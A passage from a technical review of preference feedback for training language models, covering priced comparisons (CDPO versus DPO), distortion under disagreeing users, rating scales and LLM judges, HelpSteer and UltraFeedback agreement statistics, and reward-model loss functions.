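The first two terms give the gap between the implicit rewards of the winner and the loser, and $s$ is the stated price. (An earlier method, REBEL, uses the same form of loss but with gaps from a reward model in place of stated prices.) DPO initially weights all pairs equally, while CDPO initially weights each pair in proportion to its price, and the weight falls to zero when the gap equals the price. One pair in the dataset, in which the losing response consisted only of the spreadsheet error "#NAME?", had a price of 6.34,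 so its initial weight is about 49 times that of a pair about the meaning of "nuclear family", which had a price of 0.13.

Whitfill and Slocum prove that, given accurate prices for every pair of responses to every prompt, a policy that maximises the resulting reward is the one the developer most prefers. The proof assumes that the value of money does not depend on which response the person gets.

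### The quality of the prices

The prices were hypothetical, but Whitfill and Slocum cite findings from experimental economics that real and hypothetical payments do not differ greatly. If a labeller overstates every price by the same factor, the error is harmless because the team divides each labeller's prices by their standard deviation. If labellers overstate the price of safety more than that of style, perhaps because doing so seems responsible, the exchange rate between prompts will be wrong, and that rate is the reason for collecting prices. The labellers were also pricing answers to other people's questions. In *Position*, a paper on whether annotations reflect genuine preferences, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue that people often answer without holding an opinion or construct a preference on the spot. That problem affects comparisons too, but setting a price requires more detail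 about an opinion the labeller may not have.

The labellers agreed about 67 per cent of the time on a small shared set, somewhat less often than InstructGPT's contractors did. Every other item had only one labeller.

Two further checks by Whitfill and Slocum are weaker than they look. They found that the prices had a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic distribution, and took this as evidence against the Bradley-Terry model. But that model assumes logistic noise around the true gap for each pair and does not restrict how gaps vary between pairs, so testing it would take many judgements of the same pair. They also report that CDPO predicted held-out prices with a squared error 56 per cent smaller than DPO's. Only CDPO was trained to minimise that error, so it would probably have some advantage even if the prices contained little information about strength of preference.

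### Three experiments with CDPO

In the first experiment, labellers judged two models that differed on only three prompts. They compared and priced the responses to each prompt, then said which model they preferred overall. DPO and CDPO each adjusted only how often a mixed policy copied the first model rather than the second. A method was correct if it gave more weight to the model the labeller preferred. CDPO was correct in 90.3 per cent of 401 cases and DPO in 83.3 per cent, a statistically significant difference.

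In a setting this simple, the losses can be solved by hand. DPO favours the model that wins on more of the three prompts, and CDPO favours the one with the larger total price. The experiment therefore tests whether adding up prices predicts a person's overall choice better than counting wins. The two rules disagreed in 48 cases, of which CDPO got 44 right and DPO 16. (The figures overlap because either answer was correct if the labeller was indifferent.)

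This is the most direct evidence in the paper, since it compares the outcome with what people said they wanted. But the labellers had priced the responses before they chose a model, and may have wanted their choice to be consistent with those prices. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several designs and expanded the one that looked promising, which tends to exaggerate an effect.

In the second experiment, a reward model replaced people and scored pairs of responses from UltraFeedback. The team gave CDPO the exact difference in score and DPO only its sign. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model with each method, then scored new responses with a reward model. CDPO's average gain over the untrained model was about 50 per cent higher than DPO's, and CDPO did better after 2,000 steps than DPO after more than 14,000. The advantage came from pairs with medium and large differences,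 as the theory predicts. However, the labels had no noise, and the team measured success on the same scale that supplied them, so the result is closer to an upper limit on the gain from human prices than to a forecast of it.

The third experiment used the human prices and the same training procedure. The table shows how often each trained model favoured the labeller's preferred response, and then its win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests.

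| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| All held-out pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance, as rated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard wins | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO did better than DPO on the pairs rated more important and worse on style, as intended. The size of the effects is less convincing. Both models were close to chance on the full set of pairs, so neither had learned much about the labellers' preferences. On Arena-Hard, CDPO won about 55 per cent more often than DPO, but the difference was only 2.1 percentage points, the paper gives no error bars for it, and both models lost more than nine times in ten. The importance ratings and the division into substance and style came from Claude, which saw the labels "Chosen" and "Rejected"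 when it judged the pairs.

The results also depend heavily on $\beta$, the strength of the drift penalty. The table uses $\beta = 0.1$. At 0.01, CDPO favoured the preferred response in 65 per cent of pairs and DPO in 50 per cent. At 0.25, both did so in 34 per cent, well below chance. CDPO matched or beat DPO on overall, price-weighted and importance-weighted accuracy at all three settings, but changing $\beta$ often affected the results more than changing the method did. On tests of knowledge and truthfulness, the two methods scored within half a point of each other.

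### When people disagree

So far a single developer has decided what matters. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how well comparisons serve a population whose members want different things. Each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and the goal is the highest average utility across users. A user prefers response $x$ to response $y$ with probability

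$$\sigma\big(\kappa\,(u(x)-u(y))\big)$$

where $\kappa$ (the paper writes $\beta$) sets how reliably choices follow utilities. The distortion of a method is now its worst ratio over all populations of users, given unlimited comparisons.

Some distortion is unavoidable if each user supplies one comparison. Suppose $\kappa = 4.6$, so that a user picks a response worth 1 over one worth 0 in 99 per cent of cases. About 19 per cent of users have liver disease, and only a paracetamol answer with a warning is useful to them, so they value it at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 81 per cent find the warning tiresome and value that answer at 0 and the others at 0.1. The answer with the warning then wins half its comparisons, and so does every other answer, so no method can use these data to identify which answer carries the warning. Yet the average utility of the answer with the warning is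 0.19, against 0.08 for the others, a ratio of 2.3.

The ratio arises because the logistic curve flattens. A gap ten times as large moves the win rate only about four times as far from 50 per cent, so intense preferences count for less than they should. In the worst case, the distortion for any method is at least

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

which is 2.34 at $\kappa = 4.6$ and approaches $\kappa/2$ as $\kappa$ grows. Gölz and colleagues compare RLHF and DPO, which are equivalent in their analysis, with Nash Learning from Human Feedback (NLHF). NLHF has no reward model. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in more than half of comparisons.

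| Method | Distortion without a drift limit | Distortion with a drift limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | at least about $\kappa/2$ | at least about $\kappa/2$ |
| NLHF | about $\kappa/2$ | about $\kappa/2$ |
| RLHF and DPO | between about $\kappa$ and order $\kappa^2$ | at least exponential in $\kappa$ |

The exponential figure comes from an example with three responses. Most users like the third best, find the first slightly useful and the second worthless, while a tiny minority wants only the second. Nearly every comparison in the data involves the third response. The second beats it slightly more often than the first does, because of the minority, so the reward model ranks the second above the first. If the reference model almost never produces the third response, the drift limit leaves only the other two as options, and RLHF favors the second, which most users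 find worthless. If the two responses in each pair are not drawn independently, RLHF's distortion can be unbounded. The three-response example relies on a large mismatch between the responses that users compare and those the reference model writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can perform when the two match.

Measured distortion can be much lower than the worst case. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) turned 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees into one simulated comparison per person, and used held-out ratings to measure each policy's value. The comparisons recorded only the order of the ratings, a case in which the theoretical bound is infinite. NLHF's average distortion for the worst-off of six overlapping groups was 1.28. Choosing a coffee at random did better, at 1.12, because NLHF had raised the overall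 average while making some groups worse off. A method that could serve different coffees to different groups reached 1.08, using information about who was judging but no measure of preference strength during training.

All these averages assume that utilities are comparable across people, so that 0.1 for one user is a tenth of 1 for another. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries fix each person's scale separately, so they don't provide a common unit. Gölz and colleagues provide one by giving everyone the same $\kappa$, but this treats a user who chooses consistently as having stronger preferences than one who is merely careless. In the paracetamol example, one could instead stretch every user's scale to run from 0 to 1 and explain the majority's erratic choices by a lower $\kappa$. The choices would be the same, but the answer with the warning would become the worst available, with an average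 utility of 0.19 against 0.81 for the others.

The same difficulty arises with prices when several people set them. Dividing each labeller's prices by their standard deviation gives all five labellers' prices the same spread, so a labeller who thought most of the differences trivial has as much influence as one who thought them serious.

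## Collecting scores from people and from model judges

Prices are rarely used as feedback. Most projects that need more than a binary label ask a person or a language model to give a rating on a scale, and what the scores mean depends on the question asked.

| Instrument | What the judge does | What results |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute rating | Reads one response and picks a grade, such as 1 to 7 | A place on an ordered scale |
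| Graded comparison | Reads two responses and says which is better and how strongly | An ordered size of gap, with no indication of whether either response is good |
| Rating per criterion | Grades one response several times, once for each quality | A list of grades |
| Expected grade from a model judge | Assigns a probability to every grade, which software then averages | A fractional score |

### Why the steps need not be equal

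Grades are ordinal, so equal steps on the scale need not mean equal differences in quality. On a five-point scale for the paracetamol question, a judge might give 1 to an answer with a lethal dose, 2 to one that sets the limit needlessly low, 4 to a correct answer and 5 to a correct answer in a kinder tone. Moving from 1 to 2 could save a life, while moving from 4 to 5 only improves the tone, but each adds one point.

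Averaging grades treats the steps between them as equal, and this assumption can determine which response scores higher. Suppose two judges give one response a 2 and a 5, and another response two 3s. The first response has the higher average, 3.5 against 3. But if the step from 2 to 3 is three times as large as the others, the grades 3, 4 and 5 become 5, 6 and 7. The order of the grades stays the same, but the second response now has the higher average, 5 against 4.5.

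Developers often write a description for each grade so that judges share a standard. These anchored descriptions tie each grade to something a judge can look for, but they do not make the steps between grades equal, and someone still has to settle the cases they leave open.

Graded comparisons depend less on a shared standard than scores for single responses do, because a strict judge is strict about both responses. But the steps between grades can be just as uneven, and a judge may call a poor answer "much better" than an awful one.

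### The average over a model judge's grades

To get a score from a language model, developers give it the prompt, the response and grading instructions, and ask for a number. Before it produces that number, the model assigns a probability $p(s)$ to each grade $s$. One can record the most likely grade, or calculate the expected grade:

$$\bar{s} = \sum_s s\,p(s)$$

*TrustJudge* (2025) recommends using a judge's expected grade, because two answers can have the same most likely grade but different expected grades. Suppose a judge gives each of two answers a 4 with probability 0.6, and the remaining 0.4 is on grade 5 for one answer and grade 2 for the other. The most likely grade is 4 for both, but the expected grades are 4.4 and 3.2.

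Model judges tend to bunch their grades, and a longer scale alone may not spread them out. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) counted how often GPT-4o gave both responses in a pair the same grade. Using the judge's most likely grade, 17 per cent of pairs tied on a nine-point scale and 20 per cent on a 99-point scale. Using the average of the possible grades, weighted by their probabilities and rounded to a whole number, ties fell from 16 per cent on the nine-point scale to 3 per cent on the 99-point scale. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, also found that scores based on the grade probabilities usually beat the single grade, but that the best range of grades varied with the judge and the dataset.

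The expected grade still assumes that the steps between grades are equal, and it hides uncertainty. A judge that splits its probability evenly between 1 and 5 gets the same 3 as one that puts all its probability on 3. Calculating the expected grade also requires access to the probabilities, which some commercial models do not provide. Developers can instead sample several verdicts and average them, but each one requires a full generation.

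### UltraFeedback: one model, four criteria

For UltraFeedback, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 instructions from six public datasets and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, respond to each. GPT-4 graded each of the roughly 256,000 responses from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

To reduce erratic grading, the team gave GPT-4 a description of every grade, showed it all four responses to an instruction at once, and required a rationale for each score. Grading the responses together lets the judge compare them, but it also makes each score depend on the other three responses. The rationales make every output longer and therefore more expensive.

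UltraFeedback has no agreement figures for its scores because no second judge graded the responses. However, Cui and colleagues asked three students to choose a winner or a tie in each of 400 pairs of responses, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7 per cent of the time on average, while pairs of students agreed 55 to 58 per cent of the time. Random guessing would produce 33 per cent agreement. These figures suggest that GPT-4 judged overall quality about as well as another student would, but the comparisons did not test its scores for truthfulness or honesty.

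### HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3: several people per item

The chip maker Nvidia used human judges to build its HelpSteer datasets. For HelpSteer2, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) recruited about 1,000 annotators in the United States through Scale AI, a data-labelling company. The annotators graded two responses to each of 10,681 prompts from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three people graded each response, and two more joined if the helpfulness grades differed by more than two points. The team kept the three sets of grades that agreed most closely.

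The same annotators then compared the two responses on a graded scale, and Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) released the results as *HelpSteer2-Preference*. The annotators marked one response as "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other and wrote a justification. They could reject both responses as invalid but could not declare a tie, because the team wanted them to look harder at small differences. The options are numbered from −3 to 3 with no zero, so the two "slightly better" options are two points apart, while all other neighbouring options are one point apart.

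*HelpSteer3* (2025) contains written feedback and edited responses from more than 7,000 annotators. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adds graded comparisons of 40,476 pairs of responses, with three to five annotators per pair and the same six preference strengths. Specialists judged the responses to science and programming questions, and fluent speakers judged those in 13 languages other than English.

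### How much agreement comes from filtering

Nvidia's teams measured agreement with quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the share of items to which one rater gives grade $i$ and the other gives $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected if the two raters' grades were unrelated. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Because the formula squares each difference, a disagreement of four points counts 16 times as much as a disagreement of one.

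| HelpSteer2 criterion | First round | After improvements | After final filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.43 |

The improvements included clearer guidelines, for instance on whether coherence covers earlier turns of a conversation. The team also removed annotators who often disagreed with others, kept only the three sets of grades that agreed most closely, and had people review each annotation at least twice. The final filter dropped responses whose helpfulness grades differed by more than two points, along with the other response to the same prompt. In total, the project discarded about half of its annotations. Because the team made these changes together, the figures cannot show how much each one helped. Agreement on coherence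 stayed low partly because the average response scored 3.64 out of 4, and when nearly all grades are the same, a few disagreements are enough to lower kappa.

Filtering on agreement raises kappa even when the ratings are random. If two raters choose grades from 0 to 4 at random, their kappa is 0. Dropping every item on which they differ by more than two points, about a quarter of the total, raises it to 0.5. HelpSteer2's final filter removed only about 10 per cent of items and raised kappa for helpfulness by less than 0.1. But in the graded comparisons, keeping the closest three verdicts and dropping the most disputed pairs raised kappa from 0.489 to 0.843. Removing pairs whose average verdict rounded to zero, 22 per cent of the total, brought it to 0.878. The initial 0.489 is the best guide to how far another annotator would agree with the existing ones.

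HelpSteer3's kappa of 0.89 also comes from filtered data. Such filters do not remove only mistakes. Wang, Dong and colleagues acknowledge that annotators may differ because a task is subjective, and a model cannot learn how to handle those cases from a dataset that leaves them out.

### Ratings and comparisons that disagree

Ratings and comparisons of the same responses often lead to different verdicts. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had both people and GPT-3.5-Turbo rate responses from a small model, Alpaca-7B, on a scale of 1 to 7 and, separately, compare them in pairs. They then turned the ratings into comparisons, so a response rated 5 beat one rated 4.

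The two formats produced different results on 58 per cent of 42,000 pairs for GPT-3.5 and 59 per cent of 500 pairs for people. Most of these cases involved a tie in one format and a winner in the other. The formats produced opposite winners in 8.9 per cent of all pairs for GPT-3.5 and 14.2 per cent for people, which is high given how common ties were. Among pairs with a winner in both formats, the winners differed 38 per cent of the time for GPT-3.5 and 34 per cent for people, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

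Some of this is ordinary noise. In the comparisons, people agreed with the majority of three others only 62.7 per cent of the time, with half credit when one side called a tie. Many of the ties occur because grades bunch together. GPT-3.5 gave most responses a 5 or a 6, and when its ratings were converted to comparisons, 57 per cent were ties, compared with 41 per cent for people. Judges may also attend to different things in the two formats. In one example, a dense answer won the comparison because the alternative seemed dull, but lost points for density when annotators rated it alone.

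The match was much closer in HelpSteer2, where the difference between two responses' helpfulness grades had a correlation of 0.90 with the annotators' graded comparison of them. However, the annotators compared the responses just after grading them, and the team had filtered out many disputes. Even so, annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5 per cent of pairs with equal helpfulness grades. Collecting both grades and comparisons captures these small differences but requires an extra judgement for every pair.

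Comparisons also cost more than ratings when there are many responses. Rating five responses takes five judgments, but comparing every pair takes ten, or twenty with a model judge, which should compare each pair in both orders. Bansal and colleagues paid $150 for 24,600 ratings from GPT-3.5 and $600 for 46,500 comparisons.

### Raters with different habits

Suppose Asha and Tom rate the same four responses from 1 to 7. Asha uses the whole scale, while Tom gives only 5s and 6s. Standardising a rater's scores means subtracting that rater's mean and dividing by that rater's standard deviation:

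$$z_{r}(y) = \frac{s_r(y) - \bar{s}_r}{\mathrm{sd}_r}$$

Here $s_r(y)$ is the score that rater $r$ gives response $y$. Asha's scores have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2.24; Tom's have a mean of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Response | Asha | Tom | Average | Asha, standardised | Tom, standardised | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 6 | 4.5 | −0.45 | +1.00 | +0.28 |
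| Q | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | +0.45 | −1.00 | −0.28 |
| R | 1 | 5 | 3.0 | −1.34 | −1.00 | −1.17 |
| S | 7 | 6 | 6.5 | +1.34 | +1.00 | +1.17 |

Q has the higher raw average because Asha prefers it by two points, while Tom prefers P by only one. After each rater's scores are standardised, P has the higher average, because Tom's one-point difference is two of his standard deviations and Asha's two-point difference is less than one of hers.

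Whether the second order is better depends on why Tom uses only two grades. Standardising corrects for his caution if he has firm opinions but expresses them cautiously, but it magnifies noise if he barely sees a difference and wavers between 5 and 6. The method also needs enough ratings from each person to estimate a mean and a spread, and everyone needs to rate a similar mix of responses. Otherwise, standardising would pull the scores of a rater who happened to receive only good responses down to the average.

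Differences in annotators' habits are hard to identify from the data alone. In HelpSteer3, Scale AI's annotators most often rated one response "better" than the other, while those from Translated, which handled the multilingual questions, gave weaker verdicts that clustered around zero. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to judge more decisively, or that the multilingual prompts, which came from an older collection called ShareGPT, were easier and separated the responses less. Neither explanation is enough by itself. Scale AI's annotators judged the programming questions decisively, although these also came from ShareGPT, and Scale AI's HelpSteer2 comparisons clustered around zero.

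Comparisons avoid differing standards between raters. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) concludes that when raters have different, unknown thresholds for each grade, a fine-grained ranking takes far fewer comparisons than ratings. Rescaling scores does not help when the same person's standard shifts between sittings. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined 44 cases in PRISM, a dataset of conversations with chatbots, in which one annotator rated the same response inconsistently. It classed 57 per cent as "non-attitudes", because the content gave no plausible basis for a stable preference.

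### One impression behind several criteria

Separate ratings for each criterion are useful only if they differ. In HelpSteer2, the correlation between helpfulness and correctness was 0.94, up from 0.85 in the first HelpSteer dataset. At 0.94, either grade accounts for almost 90 per cent of the variance in the other. A correlation this high is consistent with what psychologists call a halo effect, in which one overall impression influences every rating.

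Wang, Dong and colleagues argue instead that nearly all the newer responses were coherent, so factual accuracy decided which ones were helpful. The other criteria fit this explanation, as their correlations with helpfulness were 0.50 for coherence, 0.18 for complexity and 0.06 for verbosity. But a favourable impression would not push the grades for complexity or verbosity in either direction, because more of either is not clearly good or bad. The correlations alone therefore cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

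One remedy is to have different people rate each criterion, but five criteria would then require five times as many raters for each response. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* that even ordinary ratings by criterion are harder to collect than plain verdicts. An easier check is to change one quality of a response and see whether the grade for another changes.

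### Pointwise and pairwise model judges

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of check on model judges. A pointwise judge grades one response at a time, and a pairwise judge chooses between two. The judges were four open Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers told the judges to assess only whether responses followed formatting instructions, which software could verify. They then rewrote some responses to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing whether the responses followed the instructions.

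When both responses followed every instruction, the pointwise judges gave them equal scores in 85 to 93 per cent of cases. The pairwise judges declared a tie in only 2 to 7 per cent, although the prompt offered that option, and tended to choose the rewritten response. A judge that gave every response the same grade would also pass this test, so the team also tested assertive responses that broke one or more instructions. Pairwise accuracy fell sharply, especially when the response broke only one or two of the three instructions, while pointwise accuracy hardly changed.

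The paper's main figures come from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions. Rewriting the losing response reversed about 35 per cent of pairwise verdicts and 9 per cent of pointwise ones. These figures are harder to interpret because software could not check the answers and a more confident tone may sometimes improve a reply.

Pointwise judging also removes position bias, the tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. *J1* (2025) trained pairwise and pointwise judges with reinforcement learning. Its best pairwise judge gave inconsistent verdicts on up to 20 per cent of pairs when the responses swapped places, whereas the pointwise judge gave tied scores on as few as 9 per cent. The pointwise judge did better when a verdict counted as correct only if it was right in both orders.

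Many unstable verdicts concern responses that hardly differ. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini's scores for two responses differed by an average of only 0.19 points on a ten-point scale. When forced to choose, it still picked a winner, but often picked a different one when asked again. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) found position bias mostly in close pairs. One small judge, Gemma-3-4B, was almost entirely indecisive on those pairs but still ranked the candidates about as well as more consistent judges, because it judged the clear pairs correctly. Such indecision is less of a problem for a leaderboard than for training with DPO, which at the start of training gives an arbitrary verdict on a close pair the same weight as a verdict on a clear pair.

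Coarse scores can also hide a judge's bias from developers who test only the scores. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), a study of models that judge speech, found that one judge gave louder and quieter versions of a recording identical average scores, but picked the louder version 59 per cent of the time when it had to choose.

Other researchers still favour comparisons. *Who can we trust?* (2026) cites earlier work in which comparisons were more stable than absolute scores and closer to human judgement. But to save money, evaluators often compare every response with one fixed response, called the anchor. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) found that the choice of anchor matters as much as the choice of judge.

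Comparisons may outperform scores more because of where judges place scores on the scale than because comparisons order responses better. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) tested both formats against human scores for research papers. Comparisons initially did better, but their advantage disappeared once the study adjusted for each format's base rate. For similar tasks, recalibrating a judge's scores against a sample of human scores may work as well as switching to comparisons, without the need to judge every pair.

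## Reward models trained on graded judgements

A developer who has collected grades can train a reward model to predict each response's score, or train it on pairs of responses with a Bradley-Terry loss modified to account for the strength of each preference. The two losses rest on different assumptions about what a grade means.

### The losses in one notation

Regression is the simplest option. If judges gave response $y$ a score $s$, training minimises the squared error:

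$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{regression}} = \big(r_\phi(x,y)-s\big)^2$$

Rewards from a regression model keep the meaning of the scale and its assumption that all steps are equal. On HelpSteer2's scale from 0 to 4, a reward near 4 means that judges would probably call the response perfectly helpful. Bradley-Terry rewards have meaning only relative to those of other responses to the same prompt. The best pairwise model that Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained on HelpSteer2-Preference gave rewards from −33.5 to 2.7 on a benchmark, and a response with a reward of −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair. Regression therefore suits a developer who wants to discard every response below a fixed standard.

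For a pair of responses, let $\Delta$ be the winner's reward minus the loser's. The plain Bradley-Terry loss is $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$, regardless of the strength of preference. For the chat models in *Llama 2* (2023), Meta subtracted a margin $m$ from $\Delta$, with larger margins for stronger preferences. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues multiplied the loss by a weight $w$ of 1, 2 or 3 according to the strength of preference, so weighting a "much better" pair has much the same effect as including it in the dataset three times. Liu and colleagues used soft labels in their experiments on ordinal feedback, which give a probability $p$ that the winner is better instead of treating it as certain.

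In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object that developers pick these margins, weights and probabilities by hand, without a model of how judges choose a grade. They propose ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. Thresholds divide the range of possible gaps into segments, one for each grade from "much worse" through "equal" to "much better". The method assumes that a judge perceives the true gap $\Delta$ plus logistic noise and reports the grade whose segment contains the result. If that segment runs from $a$ to $b$, the grade has probability $\sigma(b-\Delta)-\sigma(a-\Delta)$. Training adjusts the thresholds together with the reward model.

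The likelihood form of the loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. The all-threshold form uses no probability model. It sums a penalty for each threshold $\zeta$, and each penalty grows as the gap moves further onto the wrong side of its threshold.

| Loss | Formula |
|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ |
| Margin | $-\log\sigma(\Delta-m)$ |
| Scaled | $-w\log\sigma(\Delta)$ |
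| Soft label | $-p\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$ |
| Ordinal, likelihood | $-\log\big[\sigma(b-\Delta)-\sigma(a-\Delta)\big]$ |
| Ordinal, all-threshold | $-\sum_{\zeta\le a}\log\sigma(\Delta-\zeta)-\sum_{\zeta\ge b}\log\sigma(\zeta-\Delta)$ |

### One pair under each loss

The slope of the loss with respect to $\Delta$, the winner's reward minus the loser's, determines how strongly the next training step widens that gap. The negative of this slope is $1-\sigma(\Delta)$ for the plain loss, $\sigma(m-\Delta)$ with a margin $m$, $w(1-\sigma(\Delta))$ when the loss is scaled by $w$, and $p-\sigma(\Delta)$ with a soft label $p$.

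In the table, "significantly better" has a margin and a weight of 3 and a soft label of 0.95, while "slightly better" has a margin and a weight of 1 and a soft label of 0.75. The ordinal rows use invented thresholds at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±2.5.

| Loss | Pull, "significantly better" | Pull, "slightly better" | Gap at which each pull reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 0.27 | 0.27 | never |
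| Margin | 0.88 | 0.50 | never |
| Scaled | 0.81 | 0.27 | never |
| Soft label | 0.22 | 0.02 | 2.94; 1.10 |
| Ordinal, likelihood | 0.82 | 0 | never; 1.00 |
| Ordinal, all-threshold | 2.11 | 0.11 | never; 1.12 |

A soft label sets a target gap of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ and narrows any gap larger than that. Margins and scaling set no target, so the gap stops growing only when training ends or when similar pairs in the data have the opposite winner. With a margin of 3, the pull is still 0.50 when the gap is exactly 3. At a gap of 4, the margin loss still widens the gap with a pull of 0.27 and the scaled loss with a pull of 0.05, while the soft label narrows it with a pull of 0.03.

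The ordinal losses combine the two behaviours. The top grade has no upper threshold, so its likelihood loss is a margin loss with a learned margin, here 2.5. For each intermediate grade, the likelihood loss is lowest when the model's score is midway between the grade's two thresholds.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues prefer scaling to margins partly because the margin loss is high, at 2.13, for a "much better" pair that the model already orders correctly by 1. The scaled loss on the same pair is 0.94. But training depends on the slope of the loss, and the table shows that the two slopes are nearly equal at this point. If the model scores the much better response 3 lower than the other, the slope has magnitude 2.86 with scaling and 1.00 with the margin. If it scores that response 3 higher, the magnitudes are 0.14 and 0.50. Compared with margins, scaling therefore trains the model more on serious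 mistakes and less on widening gaps that already have the right sign.

### Whether stated strength reflects the gap

None of these losses can help if strength is unrelated to the real difference in quality, an assumption Xu and colleagues made. According to *Llama 2*, Meta's annotators agreed more often on clearly different responses than on similar ones, which is evidence against that assumption for human grades of chatbot answers.

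The accuracy of Meta's reward model for helpfulness followed the same pattern. On held-out pairs, it picked the response annotators preferred in 81 per cent of those graded "significantly better", 68 per cent of those graded "better", 61 per cent of those graded "slightly better" and 55 per cent of those graded "negligibly better". This is weaker evidence, because the margins pushed the model to separate the strongly graded pairs most. Meta found that adding the margin could improve accuracy, especially when the two responses differed clearly.

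### Regression and Bradley-Terry on the same responses

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues could compare regression with Bradley-Terry losses on the same prompts and responses because HelpSteer2's annotators had both scored and compared the responses. They trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and measured accuracy on RewardBench, which has 2,985 tasks across chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning, each with a known better response. In some runs they trained a model first by regression and then with a Bradley-Terry loss.

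| Training | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Regression on five criteria | 92.4% |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0% |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5% |
| Bradley-Terry with margin | 91.5% |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7% |
| Helpfulness regression, then plain | 92.7% |
| Helpfulness regression, then margin | 93.0% |
| Helpfulness regression, then scaled | 93.7% |

Regression on scores and scaled Bradley-Terry on comparisons performed about equally well, and both beat the plain Bradley-Terry loss by more than a point. The margin loss used the same preference-strength grades as the scaled loss but did no better than the plain one, so what a model learns from the grades depends heavily on the loss.

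The combined result suggests that the comparisons contained information missing from the scores. When the team replaced the second-stage comparisons with pairs derived from the scores, the average across the four categories was 92.9 per cent, no better than regression alone. Training with scaled Bradley-Terry first and regression second gave 92.2 per cent.

These differences are small, and the paper gives no error bars. An accuracy near 92 per cent on 2,985 tasks has a standard error of about half a percentage point. The team also saved several versions of each model and reported the one with the highest RewardBench score, which inflates all the results. The five-criteria model scored lower than the model that predicted only helpfulness, even though the team chose the weights for the five criteria by searching for the best RewardBench score.

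More detailed feedback did not always help. Models trained to write out the annotators' reasons before naming a winner reached 88.1 per cent, while those trained only to name the winner reached 90.0 per cent. Adding preference strength to DPO also made no visible difference. On Arena-Hard, plain DPO won 52.8 per cent of comparisons, the margin version 52.6 per cent and the scaled version 52.9 per cent, with confidence intervals of about three points in each direction.

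### Learned thresholds on two benchmarks

If the thresholds are learned and every training pair falls in the right segment, doubling all the rewards and thresholds lowers the loss, so no finite rewards and thresholds minimize it. Afsharrad and colleagues prove this and add a penalty, $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared thresholds. In a run without the penalty, thresholds and rewards grew throughout training.

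Learned thresholds remove the need to choose margins by hand, but developers still have to tune the penalty weight $\lambda$. Values below 0.1 made training unstable, and values above 10 constrained the thresholds too much. The best value in between varied with the model and the dataset. With a light penalty, the thresholds jumped suddenly, and the team excluded versions of the model saved during a jump.

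The team trained three language models of seven or eight billion parameters separately on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. They tested each trained model on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, which has easy, normal and hard versions of its tasks. This gives 12 comparisons between losses. The table averages the six results on each benchmark. "Symmetric" means that the thresholds for "better" mirror those for "worse".

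| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Times best, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 75.4% | 62.8% | 1 |
| Scaled | 76.8% | 62.0% | 2 |
| Soft label | 73.8% | 59.9% | 1 |
| Ordinal likelihood, symmetric | 78.5% | 63.8% | 7 |
| Ordinal likelihood, asymmetric | 75.1% | 60.1% | 0 |
| Ordinal, all-threshold | 75.3% | 60.7% | 1 |

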